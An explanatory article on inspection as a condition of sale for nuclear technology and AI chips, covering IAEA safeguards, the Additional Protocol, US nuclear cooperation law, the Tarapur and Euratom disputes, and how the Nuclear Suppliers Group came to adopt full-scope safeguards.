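# Inspection as a condition of sale for nuclear technology and AI chips

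## What a verification condition of supply is

A verification condition of supply is a term that a seller attaches to the sale of a technology, requiring the buyer to accept inspection, monitoring or reporting. Exporters of nuclear reactors and fuel have used such conditions since the 1950s. The United States has attached them to some powerful computers since the 1980s, and more recently to the chips that train and run AI models. The state that sells or licenses the technology is the supplier, and the state or company that receives it is the recipient. The recipient typically opens its plant or data center to inspectors, and the supplier opens nothing in return.

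Suppose a government wants to buy a power reactor. The seller agrees, provided that inspectors may count the fuel, that nothing from the reactor goes into a weapon, and that the buyer resells nothing without permission. If the government decides not to buy, it owes the seller none of this. A treaty duty to accept inspections, by contrast, binds a state whether or not it buys anything.

### Duties under the treaty and conditions of sale

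Most nuclear inspection today rests on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Article IX.3, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five members meet that definition: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states, and Liou counts 186 of them in *Legally bound*.

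These 186 states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III.1 they also accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection the agency uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025 as nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals checked.

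A non-nuclear-weapon state that has never imported uranium owes this duty as much as one with twenty imported reactors. The duty also does not lapse when relations with suppliers break down. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's board that June, said that Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force and that Iran could not suspend it "under any circumstances". A state can leave the NPT, but Article X requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk.

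The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Each has instead made a voluntary offer, giving the IAEA a list of civilian facilities from which it can choose which to inspect. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, one motive for these offers was other countries' worry that inspection would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Not all sellers are exempt, though. Argentina, Japan and South Korea export nuclear goods, and as non-nuclear-weapon states they accept at home the safeguards they ask of customers.

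Article III.2 of the NPT obliges the supplier to set a condition. No party may provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make or process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. An informal group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, worked out in the early 1970s what this paragraph meant in practice. Zangger Committee (2005) explains that the paragraph matters mainly for buyers outside the NPT, who may have accepted no other obligation. The group's conditions for such a sale are that the buyer must not divert the material to explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards on what it receives, and must not re-export it to another state outside the treaty unless that state accepts safeguards too. The goods covered make up a "trigger list", so called because exporting one of them triggers safeguards.

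Suppliers can ask for more than Article III.2 requires. Since 1992 the 48-member Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has asked most recipients to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, whoever supplied it.

Article IV, by contrast, recognizes an "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article III.3 adds that safeguards should avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development. A recipient can read these provisions as a promise of access in return for giving up nuclear weapons. A supplier can answer that the right applies only if the recipient keeps its promise not to seek weapons, and that no article obliges anyone to make a particular sale. The text gives some support to both readings, and most disputes over nuclear exports involve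 this disagreement.

### Export licenses and strategic goods

A supplier state enforces its conditions through the export license, a government's permission to ship a particular item to a particular recipient. A company that ships without one breaks the law. The NSG's guidelines are not legally binding. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) explains, each member decides on licenses under its own law.

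The conditions may be written into the license or into an agreement that the two governments must make first. Major US nuclear exports require a 123 agreement, which is named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act and must normally meet nine criteria in US law. No equivalent treaty or agency exists for AI chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licenses.

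Governments treat these goods as strategic because the same machine can serve civilian and military purposes. A reactor running on uranium produces plutonium in its fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate that plutonium for new fuel or for a bomb. An enrichment plant raises the share of the uranium isotope that fissions easily. Most power reactors need a share of up to about 5% and weapons usually around 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, describes enrichment and reprocessing as two potential pathways to a nuclear weapon. Inspecting a plant on the day of delivery shows little about how it will be used later, so suppliers want inspections to continue.

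The same problem is harder to solve for AI chips. An owner can switch a data center from training a commercial chatbot to weapons design or cyberattacks by changing the software. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and swab a wall for traces of it, but a chip keeps no comparable residue of what it has computed. Chips are also small enough to send on to someone else. Checking where the chips are is therefore a separate task from checking what they do, which is much harder.

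### One state, two plants

How much a condition reveals depends on the type of safeguards. For example, a state outside the NPT might buy a reactor abroad and build a reprocessing plant with its own engineers and design.

A supplier may ask only for item-specific safeguards, which cover the supplied material or plant and what is produced with it. India, Israel and Pakistan have safeguards agreements of this kind. *The Agency's Safeguards System* (IAEA, 1968) sets out the rules.

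Safeguards on a supplied reactor cover the fuel that came with it, the plutonium that forms in that fuel, and domestically mined uranium once the state loads it into the reactor. Inspectors audit the operator's records, measure and sample the material, and check the instruments, but they may not run the plant or direct its staff.

The number of visits depends on the amount of nuclear material, measured in effective kilograms. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts as its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so a kilogram at 3% counts as 0.0009. The agency takes the largest of three figures: the reactor's inventory, its yearly throughput, and the most fissionable material it could make in a year. If the largest is 12 effective kilograms, for example because the reactor could make 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, the agency can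 make at most three routine inspections a year. Inspectors have a right of access at all times if the figure is above 60.

Inspectors have no right to enter the reprocessing plant as long as it handles only fuel from outside the agreement, and they never see the plutonium it separates. They gain access if the state sends the plant spent fuel from the imported reactor, because that fuel remains under safeguards. The state must first submit the plant's design for review. The state and the agency may then agree to limit inspectors to the storage area until the fuel moves further into the plant. If the plant cannot process the safeguarded fuel separately, the whole batch comes under inspection, and after processing the two sides agree which part of the output stays under safeguards. The inspectors' access ends once the plant holds no safeguarded material.

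If the supplier had instead insisted on full-scope safeguards, also called comprehensive safeguards, the state would have to declare all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and the home-built plant would come under inspection whatever fuel it used. Inspectors might also learn of the plant before it was built, because a rule that the IAEA's board approved in 1992 requires a state to hand over design information as soon as it decides to build. The older deadline was 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

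Full-scope safeguards still start largely from the state's own declaration. The IAEA describes them as mostly material accountancy, supported by seals and cameras. A third plant that the state had never declared would not appear in the accounts. The IAEA (2021) traces its later reforms to the discovery in the early 1990s of undeclared material and activities in two states that already had full-scope agreements.

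The result was the Additional Protocol, an agreement based on a 1997 model that gives the IAEA wider information and access so that it can look for undeclared activity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, a state must report, among other things, the use and contents of each building near a declared facility and the production capacity of uranium mines and mills. The state in the example would have to describe the workshop next to its reprocessing plant and the mine that feeds its reactor. It would also have to report certain research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can come at short notice. They can also take environmental samples (Congressional Research Service, 2017), which means wiping surfaces and testing for traces of undeclared work.

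The difference affects what the agency can conclude. For 31 states with full-scope safeguards but no Protocol, it could report for 2024 only that *declared* material had stayed in peaceful use, according to an IAEA release that Energy Jobline (2025) reposted. The stronger finding, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use, requires the Protocol, but having the Protocol does not guarantee it. In its report for 2025, the agency reached that finding for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements in force.

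The NPT does not require states to sign an Additional Protocol, but by mid-2025 the IAEA counted 144 states with one in force. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that some states ratify one to meet other states' requirements. When a seller sets the requirement, the voluntary agreement becomes a condition of supply.

### Four questions to put to any condition

Two sales "with safeguards" can differ greatly in what the condition covers, who inspects, how long the condition lasts and what happens after a breach.

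Inspections can cover one reactor, everything nuclear in the country, or, under the Protocol, workshops and mines too. Many agreements also restrict later use. A consent right, for instance, lets the supplier approve or refuse what the recipient does with supplied items, such as enriching or re-exporting them. Inspection may be a fairly light burden compared with these restrictions.

The inspectors may work for the supplier or for a third party. Some early nuclear agreements had the supplier state inspect, and the parties later asked the IAEA to take over. The supplier state still does much of the inspection of AI chips through end-use checks, in which BIS visits or makes inquiries to confirm that an item is where the buyer said it would be and is used as the buyer said. The difference matters to a recipient because IAEA rules forbid the agency's staff to disclose industrial secrets they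 learn, while a supplier's officials may serve a government whose companies compete with the recipient's.

The parties can easily overlook duration when they sign. Under the 1968 rules, safeguards on nuclear material can end when the state returns it to the supplier, when it is used up, or when the agreement expires. With the IAEA's consent, a state can also release material from safeguards by substituting an equivalent amount of the same element. Reactors run for decades, so if an agreement expires before the plant closes, the plant will operate without safeguards unless another obligation requires them.

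For breaches, the 1968 rules refer to the IAEA's statute, which allows the agency to cut off assistance, demand the return of supplied items and report the state to the UN Security Council. The NSG has no such powers. *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes it as a voluntary association with no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. Its members can stop selling, but the effect depends on how badly the recipient still needs fuel, spare parts or the next generation of equipment.

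### What the recipient can do

A recipient faced with a condition can accept it, bargain over it, refuse and go without, buy from another supplier, or build its own. Suppliers worry about the last two because they can lose both the sale and the inspection. Under the NSG's "no undercut" policy, a member that denies an export tells the others so that they can deny it too. Building at home takes longer, and its effect on inspection depends on whether the state belongs to the NPT. A state outside the NPT can keep inspectors out of a plant it builds itself, as with the reprocessing plant in the example. An NPT member avoids the supplier's extra demands, such as consent rights, but must still accept full-scope safeguards on the material in whatever it builds.

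People disagree about whether recipients who accepted the condition made a fair exchange or gave in to coercion, partly because they use different baselines to judge whether a proposal leaves the recipient better or worse off. A conditional offer gives the recipient an extra option compared with no offer at all, but compared with the access that Article IV seems to promise, it puts a condition on something the supplier already owed. AI chips have no equivalent of Article IV, so a recipient would find it harder to argue that it was owed access to them, although it may still have very few other places to buy.

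## US nuclear cooperation agreements, 1955–1989

### American inspectors in buyers' plants

Until 1954 US law allowed almost no sharing of nuclear technology with other countries. In his Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the countries with nuclear material give some of it to a new international agency, which would help other countries use it for peaceful purposes. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act the next year, and the new law let the government sell reactors and fuel to countries that first signed a cooperation agreement.

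Washington did not wait for the agency. It signed its first agreements in 1955, with Canada and Taiwan among the partners. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, counted 41 agreements with 39 countries less than two years later, 34 of them for research reactors and seven for power. (Both men had worked for the US government on the negotiations over the new agency, so theirs is an insider's account.)

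Under these agreements, the buyer promised to use what it received only for peaceful purposes, and American inspectors could check. They had access at all times to the relevant places and records, and to anyone whose job involved the supplied material or equipment. Bechhoefer and Stein called the version of these powers written for the international agency "truly unprecedented." In return, the buyer usually got a supply of fuel for at least five years, while the agency could at first count on contributions of material for only a year at a time.

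Even so, the United States planned to hand the inspections over. From the middle of 1956, its new agreements included a clause that, once the agency existed, the two governments would discuss letting it run the safeguards. If they could not agree, either could end the agreement, and the buyer would then have to return the nuclear material.

One reason to use international inspectors was that some buyers were likely to prefer them to American ones. Competition between sellers probably mattered more. If Britain or the Soviet Union sold reactors on easier terms, buyers could avoid American inspection by buying from them, and the Soviet Union was already offering material in exchange for little more than a promise of peaceful use. Rival sellers would find it easier to accept a common standard if an international agency ran it. In August 1956, Washington proposed talks on uniform rules to Moscow.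 In early 1959, Australia, Canada, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States met in London to discuss safeguards on both their own sales and the agency's projects, according to the summary in the National Security Archive's *Safeguards Nuclear Exports* (1959).

The handover took years because the IAEA had no inspection rules. According to an agency board paper in the National Security Archive, suppliers could not decide whether to transfer their responsibilities until they knew what safeguards the agency would apply. The board adopted its first rules in 1961, and three-way agreements between the buyer, the United States and the agency followed. These typically suspended American inspection rights, so that the United States could resume its own inspections if the agency's stopped.

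Buyers cared how the arrangement looked. Fischer notes in *History of the IAEA* that some presented the request for IAEA inspection as their own decision, when in practice the supplier had required it. Mexico and Yugoslavia went further and bought power reactors as formal IAEA projects so that they would appear to be dealing less directly with the seller, although the manufacturer still supplied the reactors directly.

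### Bhabha's objection

Delegates from 82 states met in New York on 20 September 1956 to settle the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Twelve countries, including India, had prepared the draft. The draft's safeguards article followed American proposals modeled on US bilateral agreements.

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy program, led the opposition to that article. He argued that inspection would fall only on states that needed help, while states able to manage alone, including those making bombs, would escape it. He was right about the draft, because a state accepted inspections only when it signed an agreement for an agency project, not when it joined the agency. Bechhoefer and Stein did not expect the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain or Canada ever to need such an agreement.

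India did not object to inspection as such. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru had told parliament in 1954 that India would limit its independence "in common with other countries" for the good of the world. He ruled out only control that was partial or dominated by certain countries, "however good their motives", according to the text of the speech published by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN.

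Bhabha also had practical complaints about the draft, which let the agency's board decide what happened to the plutonium formed in a reactor's fuel and require the state to deposit any surplus with the agency. He said this would allow "23 gentlemen in Vienna" to dominate the countries they helped. An IAEA chronology records him claiming that states had an "inalienable right" to produce and hold the fissile material their peaceful power programs required. The NPT's Article IV later used the same phrase.

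He also wanted natural uranium left out of the accounts. He opposed the rule that safeguards cover plutonium bred from supplied fuel and any material the state later breeds from that plutonium. He argued that under this rule, a country that started its program with the agency's help would never be free of inspectors.

His allies had mixed motives. The Soviet delegate, Georgy Zarubin, said that controls on recipients alone violated the sovereignty of underdeveloped countries, and that controls would be meaningful only if they also covered suppliers and came with a ban on nuclear weapons. Gerard Smith, a US official at the conference, wrote in a confidential memo that this was largely propaganda, since the Soviet Union went on to accept the text (*Observations on the IAEA Conference*, National Security Archive). France supported India on natural uranium, and Fischer attributes this to resentment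 of American efforts to keep France from getting the bomb.

According to Bechhoefer and Stein, supporters of the draft replied in general that the alternatives were worse. They argued that selling without safeguards would soon put many states in a position to build weapons, while refusing to sell would hold back countries that were short of power. On plutonium, the United States answered that the material had few peaceful uses at the time, so a state free to keep all it produced would build up a stockpile suited mainly to bombs.

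The French and Swiss delegations found a compromise on this point. A state could keep as much plutonium as it could use for research or in reactors that it was running or building, under continuing safeguards, and had to deposit the rest. Smith thought the agency had given up very little, only the power to reject a particular peaceful use of the plutonium because it disliked the design.

None of this answered Bhabha's complaint about who would be inspected. Thailand's delegate came closest, appealing to "equality and equity" and proposing an amendment that would let any state ask the agency to inspect any of its own nuclear activities. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union supported the amendment but did not indicate that they would ask for inspection themselves. Fischer recalls that the more cynical delegations thought it naive. The amendment later became part of the legal basis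 for inspections under the NPT and for the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offers to accept inspection.

The conference approved the statute unanimously, but the vote is weaker evidence of consent than it might seem. Any change to the draft needed a two-thirds majority, or more than 55 votes by Smith's count. About 30 of some 60 amendments passed, none of which the United States had opposed. India conceded on natural uranium and on later generations of material, but described its acceptance as probationary until East and West either reached a disarmament agreement or clearly were not going to.

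By 1960 the Indian government was rejecting the agency's proposed detailed rules. In a note to Washington (National Security Archive, 1960), it repeated that the system would control only countries seeking aid, which were necessarily the less industrialized ones. It added that countries recently freed from colonial rule were bound to fear outside inspection of their power supply unless the great powers accepted it too.

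The note also argued that safeguards on "hardware", meaning reactors and their components, were pointless, because a reactor could not produce a weapon without a continuous supply of nuclear material, and a country advanced enough to make a bomb could build its own reactors. India offered to accept safeguards on enriched uranium and plutonium above a fixed quantity. Bhabha raised the same distinction with the sellers. An undated British record, NonproArchive's *Page 44 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), reports that he asked whether safeguards on hardware would deter some companies from bidding for an Indian power station. The British official replied that Britain was committed to safeguards on both hardware and material, and the conversation ended without agreement.

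### The 1978 Act

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use what they supplied peacefully, but neither had required inspections. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, which India had tried to keep out of the agency's accounts in 1956. The test badly weakened the argument about hardware, because an imported reactor had produced plutonium for an explosive without any imported enriched uranium. It did not weaken the complaint that some states were inspected and others were not.

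While the main suppliers held talks on common rules, Congress changed the American ones through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which became law on 10 March 1978. Its central requirement was full-scope safeguards in any non-nuclear-weapon state that bought significant nuclear goods from the United States. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin 2026) describes how this requirement works today.

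Section 123 of the law makes the requirement a condition for new cooperation agreements, which affects future partners. Section 128 also makes it a condition for each export license. An agreement allows trade but does not guarantee any particular shipment, and every shipment of fuel needs its own license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent US agency. So a buyer with an agreement from the 1960s could find that its next delivery depended on a condition nobody had mentioned when it bought the reactor.

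Congress allowed a grace period for the full-scope condition. It applied to license applications filed from September 1979, 18 months after the Act, and to earlier applications if the first shipment would leave from March 1980, 24 months after the Act. Other license conditions took effect at once, requiring recipients to accept safeguards on the exported items, not use the exports for explosives of any kind, guard the material, and get American approval before reprocessing it or transferring it to others.

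The Act also required the president to start renegotiating all existing agreements to bring them up to the new standard. He had little power to make the other governments agree, and many were in no hurry. Progress was slow. According to Kerr and Nikitin, new agreements came into force with Japan in 1988, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1996 and Switzerland in 1998. South Korea kept its 1972 agreement until 2015.

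Another provision, section 129, cuts off exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state that explodes a nuclear device after the Act's date, ends its IAEA safeguards or materially violates them. The president can waive the cutoff if stopping exports would seriously damage US non-proliferation aims or endanger national security. Congress then has 60 days to object.

### The nine criteria of section 123

Since 1978 a new agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state has had to contain nine undertakings, unless the president grants an exemption.

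1. **Lasting safeguards.** Safeguards continue on everything supplied, and on material produced with it, for as long as the recipient has it, so the supplier's assurance outlasts the agreement.
2. **Full-scope safeguards.** The recipient must accept these, which extends the supplier's assurance to plants that it had no part in building.
3. **No explosive or military use.** The recipient may not use supplied items for any nuclear explosive or other military purpose. After 1974 the important word was "any", because it leaves no room for a "peaceful" explosion.
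4. **Return of supplied items.** The United States can demand its material and equipment back, along with any plutonium made with them, if the recipient explodes a device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. Bechhoefer and Stein had remarked of a similar power in the IAEA statute that it depended on the recipient's cooperation. It is probably more useful as a threat and as legal grounds for a claim than as a way of recovering spent fuel.
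5. **Consent to retransfer.** The recipient needs American permission to pass on supplied material or classified data. The supplier therefore has a say over who the next user is.
6. **Physical security.** The recipient must guard the material adequately. This protects the supplier against theft, a risk that exists even when it trusts the government it is selling to.
7. **Consent to enrichment and reprocessing.** The recipient needs approval before it enriches or reprocesses supplied material, or material produced in a supplied plant. If it puts Russian fuel into an American reactor, the United States has a say over that fuel too.
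8. **Consent to storage.** The United States must approve in advance where the recipient stores transferred plutonium and highly enriched uranium. It thus knows where the material closest to weapons use is, and can refuse a site that it considers unsafe.
9. **Copies and products.** If the recipient builds a plant or makes material using sensitive technology supplied under the agreement, all the other conditions apply to the result. A buyer cannot escape them by copying an imported enrichment plant.

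Only the first two terms are about inspection. Most of the others give the United States a continuing say in how the recipient runs its program, and these are the terms that caused trouble with Euratom. The law does not require a partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009.

A recipient that wants to reprocess American fuel must obtain a "subsequent arrangement" under US law. The energy secretary publishes a finding that the plan will not harm US security and sends Congress a report. For newer reprocessing plants, officials must give most weight to "timely warning", meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the state could turn the material into a bomb.

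Japan was the first country to go through this process, in August 1978, when it asked the United States for permission to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. The United States agreed, and the two governments made similar arrangements for the next ten years. Their 1988 agreement gave Japan advance consent for 30 years of shipments to Europe. Japan still needed US permission, but it could now plan on having it.

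### Exemptions and review by Congress

The president can exempt an agreement from any of the nine criteria by finding that the requirement would be "seriously prejudicial" to US non-proliferation objectives or would otherwise jeopardize security. An agreement with such an exemption is harder to get through Congress.

The president sends Congress the agreement's text, a written finding that the agreement will not create an unreasonable risk, and a partly secret assessment of its effect on proliferation. The president then consults the foreign affairs committees of both chambers for 30 days, followed by 60 days of formal review. Adjournments of more than three days don't count toward the 90 days, so the process can take much longer on the calendar, and the count starts again if Congress ends its final session. During the 60 days, a resolution is automatically introduced in each chamber. If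 a committee has not reported on the resolution after 45 days, the resolution moves forward without the committee.

An agreement that meets all nine criteria can enter into force after the review period unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents need two-thirds of both chambers to be sure of blocking the agreement. An agreement exempted from any of the criteria fails unless Congress approves it within the 60 days. According to Kerr and Nikitin, every agreement in force is non-exempt, although Congress passed a special law in 2006 that lifted some requirements for India. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that the Saudi agreement entered the same review in August 2026.

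The 1978 Act originally let Congress block an agreement by a vote of both chambers, which the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes of this type in 1983, and two years later Congress adopted the joint resolution procedure, which the president can veto.

Congress can add its own terms to an agreement. When it approved one with China in 1985, it barred export licenses until the president had certified that China would use the goods peacefully and had reported on China's non-proliferation policies. The 1989 Tiananmen crackdown led to a further suspension, and American companies could not use the agreement until March 1998.

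### Fuel for Tarapur

The American company General Electric built two reactors at the Tarapur power station, north of Bombay. In a 1963 agreement, the United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium the reactors needed for 30 years, and India agreed to use no other enriched uranium in them. India accepted safeguards on the station, and the IAEA took over the inspections in 1971.

India still held Bhabha's view of equipment. The agreement recorded India's position that it accepted the terms on equipment only because the station would run entirely on American fuel. The United States did not share this position, but the difference had no practical effect as long as it kept supplying the fuel.

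In April 1978 the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) split evenly over a license to export fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, and President Jimmy Carter authorized the shipment. The NRC approved another shipment in 1979. The grace period for accepting full-scope safeguards then expired. India would not accept them, and in May 1980 the NRC unanimously refused two more applications, for about 38 tons of fuel.

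India argued that the United States had promised it fuel until 1993 in return for safeguards at Tarapur, that India had kept its side of the agreement, and that an American law passed 15 years later could not add a condition. India said that if the United States stopped deliveries, India would be free of its own obligations, including the safeguards and the limits on reprocessing the spent fuel.

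Opponents of the sale in Congress held that India had already broken its promise to use American heavy water in the CIRUS reactor only for peaceful purposes, since they did not accept that a nuclear explosion could be peaceful. They also argued that supplying Tarapur would show other buyers that the new law could be ignored. The Carter administration supported full-scope safeguards as a policy, but argued that these applications fell within the grace period and that, if it refused them, the United States might lose its remaining controls over the fuel already in India.

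Carter overrode the NRC again in June 1980. Congress could block the export only if both chambers voted against it. The House did so in September by 298 to 98, but the Senate sided with Carter by 48 to 46.

That vote covered only those shipments. The Reagan administration sought another solution, and in July 1982, during Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. Tarapur stayed under safeguards, India did not accept them on the rest of its program, and the reprocessing question remained open. The 1963 agreement only partly supported India's position on reprocessing. It allowed reprocessing in India once both governments had determined that safeguards could work at the plant, and Washington never made that determination. India had a stronger case on full-scope safeguards, which the agreement did not require.

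### Euratom and the new consent rights

Euratom, the nuclear organization of the European Community, had far less trouble with full-scope safeguards because its non-nuclear-weapon members already accepted them under the NPT. The dispute was over reprocessing. The US-Euratom agreements of 1958 and 1960 relied on Euratom's own inspectors and let the Europeans reprocess American fuel inside the Community without US permission. The 1978 Act required that the United States have a right of prior consent.

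The Europeans said they had been promised this freedom until the agreement expired at the end of 1995. They had planned reactors and reprocessing plants around it, and the largest of these plants were in France and Britain, which already had nuclear weapons. The United States replied that the law required the same consent right from every partner, and that it still had an interest in plutonium made from American fuel inside the Community.

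Congress had foreseen the problem and allowed Euratom two years without the consent right if it agreed to negotiate. France resisted even that, and in April 1978 the United States stopped licensing exports to the Community. Exports resumed after Euratom agreed in July to hold discussions, though it wanted to wait for the results of an international study of the fuel cycle.

The talks dragged on for years. The law let the president extend the exception a year at a time if ending cooperation would seriously harm American interests. Carter did so in 1980, and he and his successors renewed it every year until 1995. The Europeans could wait because they had their own enrichment plants and could buy from the Soviet Union, so a cutoff would have hurt American fuel sellers as well as European power companies.

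The two sides signed a new agreement on 7 November 1995, and it came into force on 12 April 1996. It contained the consent right that the 1978 Act required. It also gave the Europeans long-term consent in advance, so they could keep reprocessing at their existing plants without asking each time.

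## How the nuclear suppliers adopted full-scope safeguards, 1974–2008

When India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, no supplier made full-scope safeguards a general condition of its nuclear sales. Canada did so in 1976 and the United States in a 1978 law, but a buyer that rejected the condition could still buy from France or West Germany. The suppliers began arguing over a common rule in 1975 and adopted one in 1992.

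### The London meetings

A month after the test, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards on India had been "lousy." In August he decided to bring the main exporters together in a small private meeting rather than a large public conference. The group consisted of the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) follows the diplomacy through US records.

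France was the hardest to recruit. It had nuclear weapons and a growing export business, and it had refused to sign the NPT, which it considered discriminatory. West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. French diplomats worried that countries without a nuclear industry would see the group as a cartel, and that the other suppliers would unite against France. In April 1975 Kissinger promised them in writing that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that its meetings would stay confidential. The seven governments met in London a week later. The consensus rule gave France a veto, and every later member has had one too.

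By November they had agreed on a trigger list and a set of guidelines. The guidelines took over the Zangger Committee's conditions on explosive use, re-export and safeguards for the supplied item, and added that the buyer must guard what it received. A buyer of an enrichment plant would need the supplier's permission to enrich uranium above 20%. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), a study of the British records, finds no resistance to the idea that exports should carry safeguards. Common terms suited the exporters commercially, since a supplier that imposed the same terms as its rivals would not lose sales over them. French officials said they wanted to harmonize the rules so that no supplier could use looser ones to win business.

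The guidelines applied only to sales to non-nuclear-weapon states. One of Britain's stated aims in the talks was to protect its position as a nuclear-weapon state. The members discussed inviting developing "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision, so the governments that would have to accept the conditions had no part in writing them.

Canada pressed for full-scope safeguards at the September meeting. By Britain's count, four of the seven governments supported the idea and two more would go along if France did. France refused. According to a summary of a report by the American negotiator George Vest (1975), *Memorandum from George S. Vest to Secretary of State*, the French thought the condition was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on countries that, like France, had chosen not to sign the treaty.

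Britain tried to get around this with a "contamination" rule, under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. It hoped France would dislike this almost as much and settle for a middle course, in which only sales of the most sensitive technology triggered full-scope safeguards. France offered a narrower version, covering whatever material an exported plant produced. It said this would be practically equivalent to the Canadian proposal, but the French version would have left out home-built plants running on domestic uranium.

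The United States had proposed much the same thing in its own opening paper, but Kissinger did not back Canada because he did not want to drive the French out so soon after bringing them in. A British compromise satisfied nobody, and France agreed only to return to the question later.

### The German sale to Brazil

West Germany had its own reason to resist a full-scope condition. On 27 June 1975, two months after the first London meeting, it agreed to help Brazil build eight power reactors over 15 years and to transfer the technology for the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. The deal was the largest single export in German history. In *From Bonn with love*, Bandarra (2021) draws on German and Brazilian archives and puts its value at about 12 billion marks. Brazil had not signed the NPT, so a full-scope condition would have required West Germany to give up the sale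 unless Brazil opened to inspection every civilian nuclear plant it had or might later build.

Bandarra argues that West Germany's motives were mostly domestic. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had taken office after a spy scandal and during an economic crisis, and supporters of the deal expected it to create more than 100,000 jobs. KWU, which would build the reactors, wanted a foothold in a market that American firms dominated. Few other large customers were available, because most Western industrial countries had their own nuclear industries and the Soviet bloc was closed to Western sellers.

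American officials had raised objections before the signing. *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy* records a conversation in which the West German ambassador said he thought the safeguards in the deal were good. Fred Iklé, who ran the US arms control agency, answered that the safeguards system had too few inspectors and that countries like Brazil had no economic reason to want a reprocessing plant. He said the United States had more than fifty reactors and no reprocessing plant in operation. Kissinger did not push much further, partly because he expected France to take the contract if West Germany dropped it.

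West German supporters of the sale also appealed to the NPT, which their country had just ratified. One of the negotiators said that further restrictions would violate the treaty's spirit, and a member of parliament from Schmidt's party said that joining the treaty would have made no sense if it ruled out the deal. So a seller with reactors to export could also read the treaty as a promise of trade.

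The US embassy reported, in *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*, a belief among Brazilians that the United States objected because it resented losing the contract and wanted to keep Brazil dependent. The suspicion had some basis, since an American company, Westinghouse, was already building Brazil's first power reactor. But these motives don't explain why the Canadians and the Dutch also objected.

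The Dutch had a direct say because Urenco, the enrichment company they owned with Britain and West Germany, was to supply the first fuel. At first they refused to let it do so unless Brazil joined the NPT. Brazil's foreign minister, Antônio Azeredo da Silveira, wanted to reject any legal arrangement that gave Brazil a lower status than other non-nuclear-weapon countries with civilian programs. In 1978 the parties settled on a plutonium store in Brazil under West German supervision and IAEA safeguards, and Dutch and British officials could visit the store on request.

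Brazil thus accepted unusually close supervision of what it imported, but in the same year it secretly began a second nuclear program without safeguards. The Wilson Center links this program to the terms of the German sale, which restricted what Brazilian scientists could do with any related material, technology or plant. Officials concluded that they would make real progress on enrichment only outside those terms. The item-specific safeguards appear to have worked well enough on the German technology to give Brazil a reason to develop its own. A full-scope condition would have covered both programs if Brazil had still agreed to buy.

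### Thirteen years without a meeting

President Carter's administration reversed Kissinger's approach in 1977 and lobbied the group, which had grown to 15 members, for full-scope safeguards. Most members supported the idea, but France and West Germany still opposed it. French officials talked of leaving the group or blocking further meetings, arguing that it had finished its work. In September the members agreed to publish the guidelines through the IAEA, partly to answer the charge that they were a secret cartel, and then stopped meeting.

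Stewart blames the failure mainly on France's position on the NPT, but also on American impatience. Carter cared most about stopping the spread of reprocessing, and his administration moved the debate to an international study of the fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that this had kicked full-scope safeguards "into the long grass."

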